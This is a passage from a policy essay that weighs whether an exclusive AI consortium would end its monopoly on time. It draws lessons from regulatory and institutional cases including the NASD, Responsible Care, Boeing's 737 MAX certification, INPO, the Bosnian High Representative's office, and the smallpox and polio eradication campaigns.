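Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the ruling would be hard to apply. He asked how many seats amount to control, and whether a dentist who stops practising for a short term on the board and then resumes is still active in the market. The second question would be important for a consortium whose certifiers came from AI companies and expected to go back. He also pointed out that accountants would be less likely than dentists to favour dentists, but would know little about dentistry. He called the test crude because an industry can capture a regulator in many ways without placing its own people on the board.

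The Court's test is crude, but the drafters of a treaty could apply it before the consortium existed, because it depends only on who holds the seats and who reviews their decisions. It does not need the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

### Stock dealers who policed themselves

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) used to regulate American securities dealers and run the Nasdaq stock market, where many of them traded. Its most influential members were the market makers, dealers who offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They earn the difference, called the spread. In the early 1990s prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest ordinary spread was 12.5 cents. If dealers avoided odd eighths, such as 1/8 and 3/8, the narrowest spread became 25 cents, and someone who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay $125 more.

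Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares, including Apple. Neither trading volume nor the other usual influences on spreads explained their absence, which suggested that dealers were tacitly colluding. Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994), in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco Systems and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and spreads fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day.

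*Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offers an innocent explanation based on preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whoever quotes the best price, so a dealer gains little by quoting a better one. In its data, ordinary economic characteristics explained which shares lacked odd eighths, and the pattern was stable over time. Preference trading does not easily explain the sudden change in May 1994, however, because newspaper articles do not immediately change how brokers route orders.

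The SEC, the federal regulator that oversaw the NASD, published the results of its own investigation in August 1996. It found that dealers who narrowed their spreads had received phone calls complaining about it, and that other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department found any sign of an express agreement. The dealers did not need one, because they shared what a member of an NASD committee had called an "ethic".

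The NASD had known the main facts for years. In June 1990 its Trading Committee discussed the convention and the calls, decided that the matter was internal, and left it to a trade association of dealers. In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's top management a memo that described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who broke the convention, and recommended protecting those dealers. The NASD did not investigate. Its leaders treated wide spreads mainly as a commercial problem, because companies might move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange. When Christie and Schultz published their findings, the NASD publicly denied them and paid for research to discredit them. One of its contracts with an outside economist let it block publication for $1,000.

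The NASD also had some control over who could enter. Many market makers disliked both a system that automatically executed small orders at their quoted prices and the firms that traded heavily through it. In New York, two committees made up largely of people from market-making firms helped review applications for NASD membership. From 1993 they singled out applicants who seemed likely to use the small-order system. The SEC found that they delayed some applications substantially, applied criteria that were not in the rules and pressed applicants to accept restrictions on their use of the system. The NASD replied that the committee members had real regulatory concerns, and some of them may have. An AI consortium that assessed whether other developers were ready could delay them just as easily by asking for more documents.

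Enforcement against the market makers was weak until the SEC took an interest. Dealers often "backed away", refusing to trade at the price they had quoted. The NASD brought two formal cases for backing away in 1991, two in 1992, none in 1993 and two in 1994 against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which were mostly the larger ones. In 1995, after learning of the SEC's concern, it brought 13. Cases about late trade reporting rose from three to 16 in the same year.

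The New York Stock Exchange's record suggests that a self-regulatory organization with a private stake can still enforce some rules well. Dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09% on the exchange. Part of the difference may come from technology, since Nasdaq relied on many separate dealers to report their own trades.

The NASD settled without admitting or denying the findings. It gave people from outside the industry a majority on its board, took away the committees' power to veto prosecutions, and promised to spend $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over about five years. It also moved regulation and the stock market into separate subsidiaries, but it still owned both. A decade later, the SEC's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* (2006) approved new rules for Nasdaq's full separation from the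 NASD. If a consortium set up its certifier as a subsidiary, making the certifier independent might similarly take years, possibly longer than exclusivity was meant to last.

### Responsible Care, a programme without penalties

The dentists and the dealers protected their income, whereas the American chemical industry was trying to repair its reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

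*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes the programme as ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices in all. The codes specified practices but set no targets for results. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but it chose the amount, and in practice it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but at the time of the study it had never done so, partly because antitrust rules often limit how far competitors may punish each other.

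Researchers disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Optimists expected companies to improve because meetings would embarrass laggards, spread new norms and pass on useful techniques. Pessimists expected dirty companies to join to improve their reputations and then do little. They also feared that membership would make all companies look alike, so outsiders would find it harder to identify the worst ones.

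King and Lenox tested these predictions by comparing the toxic emissions of members' plants with those of other chemical plants. Members improved more slowly, and the researchers concluded that industries will find it difficult to maintain effective self-regulation without explicit penalties. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's later *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) covered 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies' choice of whether to join. It estimated that the programme raised the toxicity-weighted air pollution of members' plants by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it, while pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

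The same two researchers also studied accidents, and estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of one at a member's plant by about 69%. Both estimates depend on statistical assumptions about why companies joined, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But the contrast between accidents and emissions makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

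Harm from a consortium would be divided in a similar way. An accident with one of its models would damage the consortium itself, so its staff would have good reason to be careful even without supervision. Needless delay would harm patients, companies and countries outside it. Judging by Responsible Care, voluntary standards might work well for preventing accidents inside the laboratory but poorly for ending exclusivity.

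The industry disputed that the findings still applied. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who replied that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification. Lenox said that the industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his co-author later cited a federal report that credited their research with helping to improve the programme. He argues that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, on impartial checks (often by third parties), and on a forum where members can revise the rules.

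### Boeing and pressure to certify quickly

Incumbents in these cases mostly gained by excluding others or leaving things as they were. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, want a certifier to approve new models, because they cannot deliver them without a certificate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates, but American law lets it delegate much of the inspection and approval to engineers who work for the manufacturer. The delegated work is self-certification, but the arrangement is not self-regulation in the strict sense, because the FAA is a public agency that writes the rules, chooses what to delegate and can take the work back.

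For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected, paid and managed these engineers, although they were supposed to represent the FAA. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings.

A September 2020 report by the majority staff of the House transportation committee described intense financial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and efforts to hold down costs and keep to the schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the new model in a simulator, so it had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a survey Boeing conducted in November 2016, 39% of the certifying engineers who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about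 the consequences of reporting it.

The committee's report came from one party's staff, but other investigators reached similar conclusions. In 2019, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries had already found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certifying engineers. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. But an expert committee appointed by the department defended delegation in January 2020, arguing that the system had a strong safety record and that the FAA could not match the industry's expertise. Delegation had worked for decades before the 737 MAX, so the case shows that schedule pressure can corrupt it but not how often it does.

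Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act gave the FAA the power to approve the individual engineers a manufacturer selects and required the agency to assign them advisers. The Act made it illegal for managers to interfere with the engineers' work. It also restricted the delegation of critical new design features until the FAA has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

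In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing had reorganized the management of its certifying engineers in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Some opportunities remained because managers could still affect the engineers' salaries and furlough ranking. Legal protection was therefore of limited help to the engineers, who, like the auditors in Gujarat, still depended for their income on the company they were checking.

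A consortium could face the same pressure whenever someone was waiting for a certificate. A contractor might have promised customers a product by a certain date, or a treaty might set a deadline that the members were determined to meet. The risk would be greatest for tests late in the schedule, because finding a fault then would cause the longest delay.

### Why the nuclear operators did better

The American nuclear industry has the best reputation for self-regulation. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade its performance. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied INPO in detail in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and judged it largely successful. In 2011 the presidential commission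 on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling.

Admirers of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations usually first mention the condition that gave Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* its title. A serious accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, so every company had a stake in safety at the others' plants. Most of the companies were local monopolies that rarely competed, so they could share information about faults without helping a rival. Chief executives learned each other's grades at private meetings, where a bad grade was embarrassing. Poor performance could also raise a company's insurance costs.

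INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. King and Lenox contrast this with Responsible Care, and report that INPO twice revealed its own assessment of a member to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The best-known example of the regulator's importance is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which INPO had criticized for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left. INPO evidently had more influence once the government had acted.

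INPO also missed years of corrosion during its visits to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost entirely through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC became stricter during the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's improvement was due to INPO.

An exclusive AI consortium would lack several of these conditions. It would have no peers to embarrass it, and no other company could lend it engineers for an inspection. It would share the nuclear operators' fear of accidents, but this would mainly encourage caution. INPO never had to decide whether new companies could build reactors or whether its own work was finished, so its success is better evidence of how a consortium would run its laboratory than of when it would give up its monopoly.

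### A government ready to step in

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model that helps explain why a regulator in the background matters so much. In the model, agents such as stockbrokers compete for customers and can cheat them. The agents' self-regulatory organization decides how often to investigate and how to punish, to maximize its members' welfare. The model predicts that the organization will investigate less often than customers would like, and that its control over enforcement will give the agents considerable market power despite their competition.

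A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a broker could steal 100 from a client, and investigators would catch a theft with probability q. A broker who is caught must return the money and loses the fee, w. An honest broker earns w. A dishonest one earns w + 100 if nobody notices, so theft is worth (1 − q)(w + 100) on average. The broker stays honest only if

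w ≥ 100(1 − q) / q.

If investigators catch half of all thefts, the fee must be at least 100. The minimum falls to 25 if they catch 80%, and to about 11 if they catch 90%. Competition can't push the fee below this minimum, because clients know that a cheaper broker would steal from them. Brokers therefore earn more when their own organization investigates less, even if none of them steals.

Now suppose the government could take over the investigations. They would cost it more, so it would step in only if the organization caught fewer than 80% of thefts. The organization would then choose to catch 80%. Clients would pay 25 instead of 100, and the government would never have to investigate anyone. DeMarzo and colleagues prove more generally that the threat of government enforcement makes the organization stricter by just enough to keep the government out. Customers do better when the government's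 own standard is stricter.

*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment that confirmed the model's predictions, including that oversight can remove much of the market power even when the government is the less efficient investigator. The experimenters chose conditions to match the theory, so the result is better evidence that people understand such incentives than that real industries respond to them. The NASD's sudden interest in dishonoured quotes in 1995 also fits the model, and although this evidence is less clear-cut, it comes from a real regulator. Responsible Care may fit too, since a programme that existed largely on paper may have been just enough to hold off new laws.

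Self-regulation can also weaken other checks. In a second model, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007, *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*) found that investigations by a self-regulatory organization can replace the penalties customers would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere, and can leave customers worse off. If a consortium published its own impressive safety audits, member states might see less need to pay for audits themselves.

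The first model predicts that a consortium would move towards opening only as fast as necessary to prevent someone else from taking over the decision. If governments were known to tolerate five years of needless delay, they should expect a delay of slightly less than five years. But it is hard to identify who would take over, because the governments behind a consortium would be its founders, its voters and, in Forethought's plan, its shareholders. The NASD, by contrast, answered to the SEC, and nuclear operators answered to the NRC, and neither agency owned a share of the business it oversaw.

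Those governments would fail the last of the Supreme Court's four requirements because they would be market participants. The United States, as majority shareholder, would have the most power to end a needless monopoly but would also lose the most profit by doing so. It would be rather like an SEC that received half of the dealers' spreads. This conflict of interest would matter less if the consortium made little money or if a government cared much more about security than revenue, but a treaty's drafters could not count on either.

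Courts would be an obvious alternative, since a court decided the dental board's case. But international organizations usually have immunity from national courts, so the treaty would have to waive that immunity or create its own tribunal. Judges would also need technical advice, much of it from the consortium's current or former staff.

National parliaments might be a more credible threat. The ban on outside development would depend on national laws, and a parliament could repeal its own country's law without asking the consortium. Repeal by the American Congress could be especially effective, because many of the strongest potential competitors are American. But one country's repeal could end exclusivity everywhere before anyone had judged whether that was safe. The consortium might also open development too early if it hurried to prevent a repeal.

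States outside the consortium could threaten to start their own programme. This would probably get the consortium's attention, but it would also revive the race the consortium was meant to prevent. These states would also have little reason to wait until opening was safe, so their pressure would be a poor guide to when the consortium should open.

The treaty could instead let members that held no equity and had no AI companies waiting to enter review exclusivity and decide by majority whether to end it. These members would come closest to meeting the Court's fourth requirement, but to meet the first they would need to understand the evidence. The SEC could expose the NASD's failures because its own staff had analysed the trading data, and the NRC has its own inspectors. If the reviewing states let their AI experts leave for the consortium, their threat to step in would be much weaker.

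## International bodies that had to declare their own work finished

Unlike the dental board and the NASD, a few international bodies had tasks they could complete, and governments had to settle who would decide that the work was over. None of these bodies held a monopoly on a valuable technology, so their staff had less to lose than a consortium's would. Any delay caused by self-interest would therefore probably be worse in a consortium.

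### The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda

The United Nations (UN) Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) in 1993 and a similar tribunal for Rwanda in 1994. The tribunals tried people accused of genocide and other grave crimes, and neither had an end date. The ICTY's own president, Judge Claude Jorda, outlined the first plan for closing in 2002, and the Council endorsed it in August 2003 (ICTY, 2004). Under the plan, investigations would end by the close of 2004, first-instance trials by the close of 2008, and all work in 2010. To meet these dates, the ICTY would concentrate on the most senior suspects.

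The ICTY therefore wrote much of the condition for its own closure, but it did not certify that the condition had been met. Its president and prosecutor had to send the Security Council an assessment of their progress every six months, according to the ICTY's *Legacy website of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia*, and the Council decided how to respond. The Rwanda tribunal closed in 2015, five years late, and the ICTY closed in 2017, seven years late.

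The usual explanation is that suspects were still at large. According to UN summaries, tribunal officials briefed the Council on possible difficulties in meeting the 2008 date as early as October 2003, and warned in 2004 that the plan was at risk unless states helped to find and arrest suspects. The two most wanted men, the Bosnian Serb leaders Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, were still free in early 2008. Serbia arrested Karadžić that July and Mladić in May 2011, five months after the ICTY was due to finish all its work.

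Late arrests cannot fully explain the delays, however. The ICTY's last judgment, in November 2017, concerned six Bosnian Croat leaders who had surrendered in April 2004. The Rwanda tribunal's last judgment, in December 2015, concerned six people from the Butare region, including a former minister who had been in custody since 1997. Both tribunals would probably have missed their completion dates by years even if every suspect had been in custody by mid-2004. The cases of suspects arrested late did take up courtrooms and lawyers, so they may have slowed these older cases too.

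Joint trials with six defendants, hundreds of witnesses and long appeals are slow wherever they take place. Thoroughness also kept judges and lawyers employed, which makes it hard to tell diligence from self-interest. But the ICTY sent 13 of its accused to national courts when it could have tried them itself, which we would not expect from an organization trying to prolong its existence.

### Staff who leave before the end

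As closure approached, many of the tribunals' lawyers left early, a problem that Niskanen's theory does not cover. A lawyer whose post would disappear in a year or two had good reason to accept any decent job that came up. ICTY presidents repeatedly told the Council that these departures were delaying trials and judgments. The tribunals wanted to pay a bonus to people who stayed to the end, but the UN General Assembly did not grant one. In 2008 it allowed them only to offer contracts that ran until each post was due to be abolished.

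An example with invented numbers shows how much departures can delay the work. Suppose a full team could finish in three years, but a quarter of the remaining staff leave at the end of each year and nobody replaces them. After three years the team has done only 77% of the work. It finishes after about 4.8 years, with about a third of the original staff. An observer who saw only the missed deadline might conclude that the staff had prolonged the work to keep their jobs.

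A consortium would have some protection against staff leaving early, because frontier jobs elsewhere would be illegal until the market opened. That protection would fail near the end, when companies preparing for the new market could recruit its best people months before opening, just as it needed them for the last safety tests. Opening might then come late because the tests were unfinished, or early because the people who would have insisted on finishing them had left. A bonus for staying until a fixed date would help, but one paid only on opening would give staff an incentive to declare the work complete.

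### A temporary successor

In 2010 the Council created the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals to take over the work that remained when the tribunals closed. In *The UK will continue to work with others to secure the Mechanism's*, Colin McIntyre, a legal adviser to the British government, reminded the Council that it had agreed then that the Mechanism should be small and temporary, and that its size and functions should diminish over time.

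The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT) still exists. In December 2025 it was protecting about 3,200 victims and witnesses, according to a UN summary of a Security Council debate on its planned closure. Council members discussed moving its archives and its support for national prosecutors to the UN Secretariat. On 12 June 2026 they were still debating how to close it in an orderly way, according to UN News' *Security Council weighs future of UN war crimes mechanism as closure nears* (2026). Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council, expected a resolution on the Mechanism that month in its *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Mechanism's president, Graciela Gatti Santana, thanked her staff for carrying on despite "continuous professional insecurity", according to IRMCT's *President Gatti Santana briefs the UN Security Council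 on progress*.

Some of these duties are necessary and have no natural end. A witness, for example, may need protection for life. A consortium would have similar lasting duties, such as guarding old model weights and keeping records of dangerous failures, but none of them requires a ban on other developers. If the treaty assigned these duties to another body from the start, the consortium could not use them to argue for keeping its monopoly.

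### Bosnia: from a closing date to closing conditions

The Office of the High Representative (OHR) oversees the civilian side of the Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995. The agreement divided Bosnia into two largely self-governing parts, the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. The High Representative answers to the Peace Implementation Council, a group of states and organizations that supports the agreement, and in practice to the council's Steering Board. In 1997 the council gave the High Representative the "Bonn powers" to make binding decisions and remove elected officials (Security Council Report, *Bosnia and Herzegovina*, 2026).

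In June 2006 the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council agreed to close the Office of the High Representative (OHR) in Bosnia on 30 June 2007. The Council's *Communique by the PIC Steering Board* (2006) announced immediate preparations for closure, but also a review in early 2007 to confirm the date. At the review, the High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, asked for another year. In OHR's *High Representative’s press conference following the Peace Implementation Council’s session* (2007), he acknowledged that Bosnia had organized its own elections, that security had improved and that the economy was growing by about 5% a year. But he thought its politicians had not yet taken responsibility for the country, and he called the situation in the region potentially volatile. The Steering Board accepted his view and aimed for June 2008 instead.

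Schwarz-Schilling had recommended keeping the office he headed open longer, and the governments had relied on his analysis. He had little to gain personally, though, because he was about to leave the post. Some governments may already have been wary of what the office would ask for. In a leaked 2006 cable, WikiLeaks' *Cable 06SARAJEVO3203*, a US diplomat insists that the office's assessment should not add new benchmarks for closure.

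In February 2008 the Steering Board stopped setting dates for closing the office and set conditions instead. Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of office* reported that Bosnia would have to meet five objectives and that two further conditions had to be fulfilled. These are now known as the "5+2 agenda". The Board was endorsing recommendations from the High Representative, by then Miroslav Lajčák, and the objectives came from his office's own work plan (Peace Implementation Council, 2008). Lajčák explained that "we have selected the key ones" from a long list of known priorities (OHR, 2008).

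The table shows where each condition stood in 2026. For the five objectives, the last column gives OHR's own assessment from its *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026).

| Condition | What Bosnia had to show in 2008 | Position in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State property | An acceptable and lasting division between levels of government | No progress; a solution is highly unlikely soon |
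| Defence property | An acceptable and lasting settlement | Still needs a state-level law |
| Brčko, a self-governing district | Completion of the arbitrators' final award | Generally positive trend |
| Fiscal sustainability | A permanent formula for sharing indirect taxes, and a national fiscal council | Fragile; state institutions on temporary financing |
| Rule of law | A war-crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a strategy for reforming the justice sector | No progress on new laws for the courts and the judicial council |
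| Agreement with the European Union (EU) | Signature | Signed in June 2008 |
| Steering Board's positive assessment | Full compliance with the Dayton Agreement | Not given |

The rule-of-law objective has changed since 2008. Bosnia originally had to adopt two strategies and one law, and by May 2010 the objective counted as complete, provided that Bosnia sustained it. Sixteen years later the office was faulting Bosnia for not passing two other laws that the 2008 declaration had not named. Both may well be good laws, but "entrenchment of the rule of law" is so broad that whoever monitors it can easily find unfinished work.

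The last condition is even more open-ended. The office monitors progress, but the states that appoint its head make the final assessment, so they could keep the office open after Bosnia had met all the other conditions. The office therefore only partly certifies its own work, although it suggested the test and supplies most of the evidence. If a consortium's treaty required a "positive assessment of global readiness", its members could likewise withhold that assessment after every other condition had been met.

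### Whose interest kept the Bosnian office open?

The staff do not seem to be the main obstacle to closing the office, since they did not or could not protect their own numbers. The office had 670 staff and 19 local offices in May 2000, according to OHR (2000). Since July 2025 it has had about 100 staff, according to OHR's *General Information*. Of its 21 international staff, 17 are on loan from governments and presumably have jobs to return to. Its Bosnian employees, about 80 people, have more to lose from closure, but they have no vote on it.

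The states that decide whether to close the office also fund it. In 2013/14 the EU contributed 53% of its budget of about €7 million and the United States 22%, according to *Office of the High Representative in Bosnia and Herzegovina (OHR)*. Closing the office would save them money, whereas shareholders in a profitable AI consortium would lose income by ending its monopoly. The Bosnian case therefore suggests that a temporary arrangement can last for decades even when no one profits from it.

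Unfinished work explains more of the delay. Republika Srpska rejects the Constitutional Court's decisions on state property, so the first objective remains unmet. Its government also wants the office closed and argues that the 5+2 agenda has no legal legitimacy, as RTV Slon's *Uoči sjednice UN-a* (2026) reported. Republika Srpska is therefore blocking a condition for closing the office even though it is the party most eager to close it, perhaps because it cares more about the property. The High Representative can impose laws, but the 2008 declaration requires the Bosnian authorities to meet the objectives themselves.

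A consortium could face the same problem. If its exclusivity ended only when every major state had adequate controls on AI, one state that resisted inspections could prolong the monopoly, even while demanding its end. A condition that a large majority of states could satisfy would be harder to obstruct, but it would leave the world exposed to whatever the remaining states did.

In July 2021, China and Russia tried to restore a closing date by proposing a Security Council resolution that would have supported the new High Representative, Christian Schmidt, for one year and then closed the office. Only they voted for it, and the other 13 members abstained. Western members have traditionally opposed any timetable that ignores the 5+2 agenda, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

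Their unity weakened in 2026. Schmidt announced in May that he would step down, and several media reports suggested that the United States had pressed him to go. The American representative, Tammy Bruce, told the Security Council that the office was never meant to be permanent and that the next High Representative would have far fewer powers, European Western Balkans reported in *Schmidt warns of Bosnia's "silent deconstruction"* (2026). Britain still supported a High Representative with full powers, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ambasada Velike Britanije*.

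In June the Steering Board failed to agree on a successor to Schmidt as High Representative (Xinhua, *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative*, 2026). The United States, which had backed an Italian diplomat, blamed the Europeans and said it would have to reassess its own role (Özdemir, *Bosna Hersek'te yeni yüksek temsilcinin seçimi konusunda uzlaşı sağlanamadı*, 2026). On 30 June the Board made Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, acting head under its political guidance and set 14 July as its target for a permanent appointment (Federalna, *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH*, 2026). Dnevnik.ba reported that month that Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, had confirmed that the EU and the United States both want the office to close (*Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a*, 2026).

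The Office of the High Representative in Bosnia was still open at the end of the year. In October it reported no progress on the 5+2 agenda, and only Russia and China questioned the office's existence in the Security Council's discussion, according to 24 часа's *ООН удължи мандата на ЕУФОР в Босна и Херцеговина*. Some states had not paid their contributions, which left the office about €700,000 short on a budget of nearly €6 million, according to Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN*. After the Steering Board's December meeting, Louis Crishock was still acting head and still urging Bosnia's leaders to make progress on the agenda, according to N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*.

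The office's prospects changed in 2026 because its most powerful sponsor had lost patience with it, even though the conditions had barely changed. Governments can shrink such a body by withholding money and powers, without having to decide whether its work is complete.

No one can say whether 2007 would have been the right time to close the office. Bosnia has not gone back to war, but we would expect that both if the office had kept the peace and if the country no longer needed it. One option before the Security Council in October was an independent review of the office's remaining functions and of progress on the agenda, according to Mondo's *Savjet bezbjednosti UN*. Such a review would have been more useful in 2008, before the office's own priorities became the test for closing it.

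### How outsiders certified the end of smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) led the campaign against smallpox but had a Global Commission, rather than the people who ran the campaign, judge whether the disease was gone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The commission, made up of scientists and health officials from many countries and led by the Australian virologist Frank Fenner, certified eradication in December 1979. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, accepted the finding in May 1980.

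The commission relied on country-by-country checks that had begun in 1973. A country had to go at least two years without a smallpox case while searching well enough to find one. Its health service then reported on how it had searched. An international commission of outsiders read the report and travelled to places where the disease was most likely to have survived, such as border areas and districts with poor records. Its members asked villagers whether they had seen the disease and looked for pockmarks on children too young to have caught it before the supposed last case. Laboratories tested samples from patients with similar rashes, and in 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a case that proved to be smallpox.

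A calculation shows why two years was enough. One smallpox patient infected the next after roughly 15 days, so a surviving chain of infection would have passed through about 48 generations in two years. Even if a search had only a 10% chance of noticing each generation, the chance of missing all 48 would be 0.9⁴⁸, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the chances were independent, but real searches could miss the same remote village repeatedly, so the commissions went to look for themselves.

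The separation was incomplete, since some commission members had worked in the campaign and WHO staff prepared much of the evidence. But the programme's staff had little reason to hide a success. Its international team was small, many of its members were on short contracts or on loan, and WHO was building up a new childhood vaccination programme that needed similar skills. An outbreak among people who no longer vaccinated their children would have exposed a false claim of success.

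Certifying AI safety would be much harder than certifying the end of smallpox. Smallpox spread only between people and nearly always left visible signs, so a long period without reported cases was strong evidence that it was gone. But years without an accident under a ban would provide little evidence about what new developers would do once they were allowed to build.

Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, still hold stocks of the smallpox virus. The Assembly recommended in 1996 that they destroy the stocks in June 1999, then postponed this until 2002 at the latest, and then gave up on a fixed date. The United States and Russia argued that scientists still needed the live virus to develop tests, drugs and vaccines. They may have been right, but the states with exclusive possession had a strong say in whether it was still justified. An AI consortium would resemble those two laboratories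 more closely than the smallpox campaign.

### Polio, where many jobs depend on the disease

The campaign against polio has been running since 1988 and was meant to finish by 2000. It also has independent certifiers, a commission for each WHO region and a global one above them. They require at least three years without wild virus before they certify. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread unseen for longer than smallpox could. Health workers therefore have to investigate every child with sudden limp paralysis, and in many places they also test sewage.

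The three-year rule has already prevented one mistake. WHO took Nigeria off its list of countries with endemic polio in September 2015, after a year without a case. In August 2016 new cases appeared in Borno state, where the armed group Boko Haram had kept health workers out, and genetic tests showed that the virus had been circulating there unnoticed for about five years. The regional commission had not yet certified Africa free of wild polio, and did not do so until August 2020.

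WHO had far more to lose from ending its polio work than it did with smallpox. In 2016–17 polio made up about a fifth of its budget and paid for more than 1,000 posts, many of them in poor African countries. Staff in these posts often also tracked measles, ran vaccination campaigns and responded to outbreaks of other diseases. Without the polio money, some countries would have lost much of their capacity for disease control, so health ministries as well as WHO staff had reason to dread losing it.

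There is little sign that this seemingly strong incentive to delay has caused any delay. Wild polio still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where recorded cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024. WHO staff could not have produced those cases, and the certifiers could not have ignored them. WHO has also been moving work off the polio budget before eradication is complete. In January 2022 it began funding this work from its main budget in more than 50 countries that were already polio-free.

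By 2025 the more pressing danger was that the money would run out too soon. In October the partnership behind the campaign announced that it would have 40% less to spend in 2026 and was $1.7 billion short of what it needed up to 2029. Donors pledged about $1.9 billion in December, some of which had been expected, and the partnership put the remaining gap at $440 million. The campaign has to cut staff while the virus is still spreading, and staff self-interest does not explain that.

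Polio also shows how an accurate certificate can lead to a harmful decision. In September 2015 the global commission correctly declared that wild type 2 poliovirus, one of three types, had been eradicated. In April 2016 about 155 countries therefore stopped using the part of the oral vaccine that protected against type 2. But the weakened virus in that vaccine could spread where few children were immune and eventually regain the ability to paralyse. Outbreaks multiplied after the change, and more than 3,000 children were paralysed. In 2024 a review commissioned by the partnership called the switch an "unqualified failure".

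The certifiers had determined whether the wild virus was gone, but the decision to stop vaccinating against it also depended on whether stopping was safe. Similarly, a consortium might get an honest certificate that its own models were safe, and governments might take this as permission to open the market to developers whom nobody had examined. The sunset condition would have to cover what happens after the market opens as well as what the consortium achieved before then.

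### The chemical weapons inspectors and their seven-year limit

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the treaty that bans these weapons since 1997. Its inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents. In July 2023 the United States destroyed its last munition in Kentucky, and the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles were gone. States that owned the weapons had missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012, partly because American communities near the storage sites fought plans to burn them.

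Most of the OPCW's professional staff may serve for no more than seven years. Member states wanted an organization without lifelong careers, but the limit also reduces what each person loses when a task ends, since an inspector in 2023 would have had to leave within a few years anyway. Even without the limit, the OPCW could hardly have withheld the certificate by claiming that the work was unfinished, because its inspectors stood beside the furnaces and the American government was counting the same munitions.

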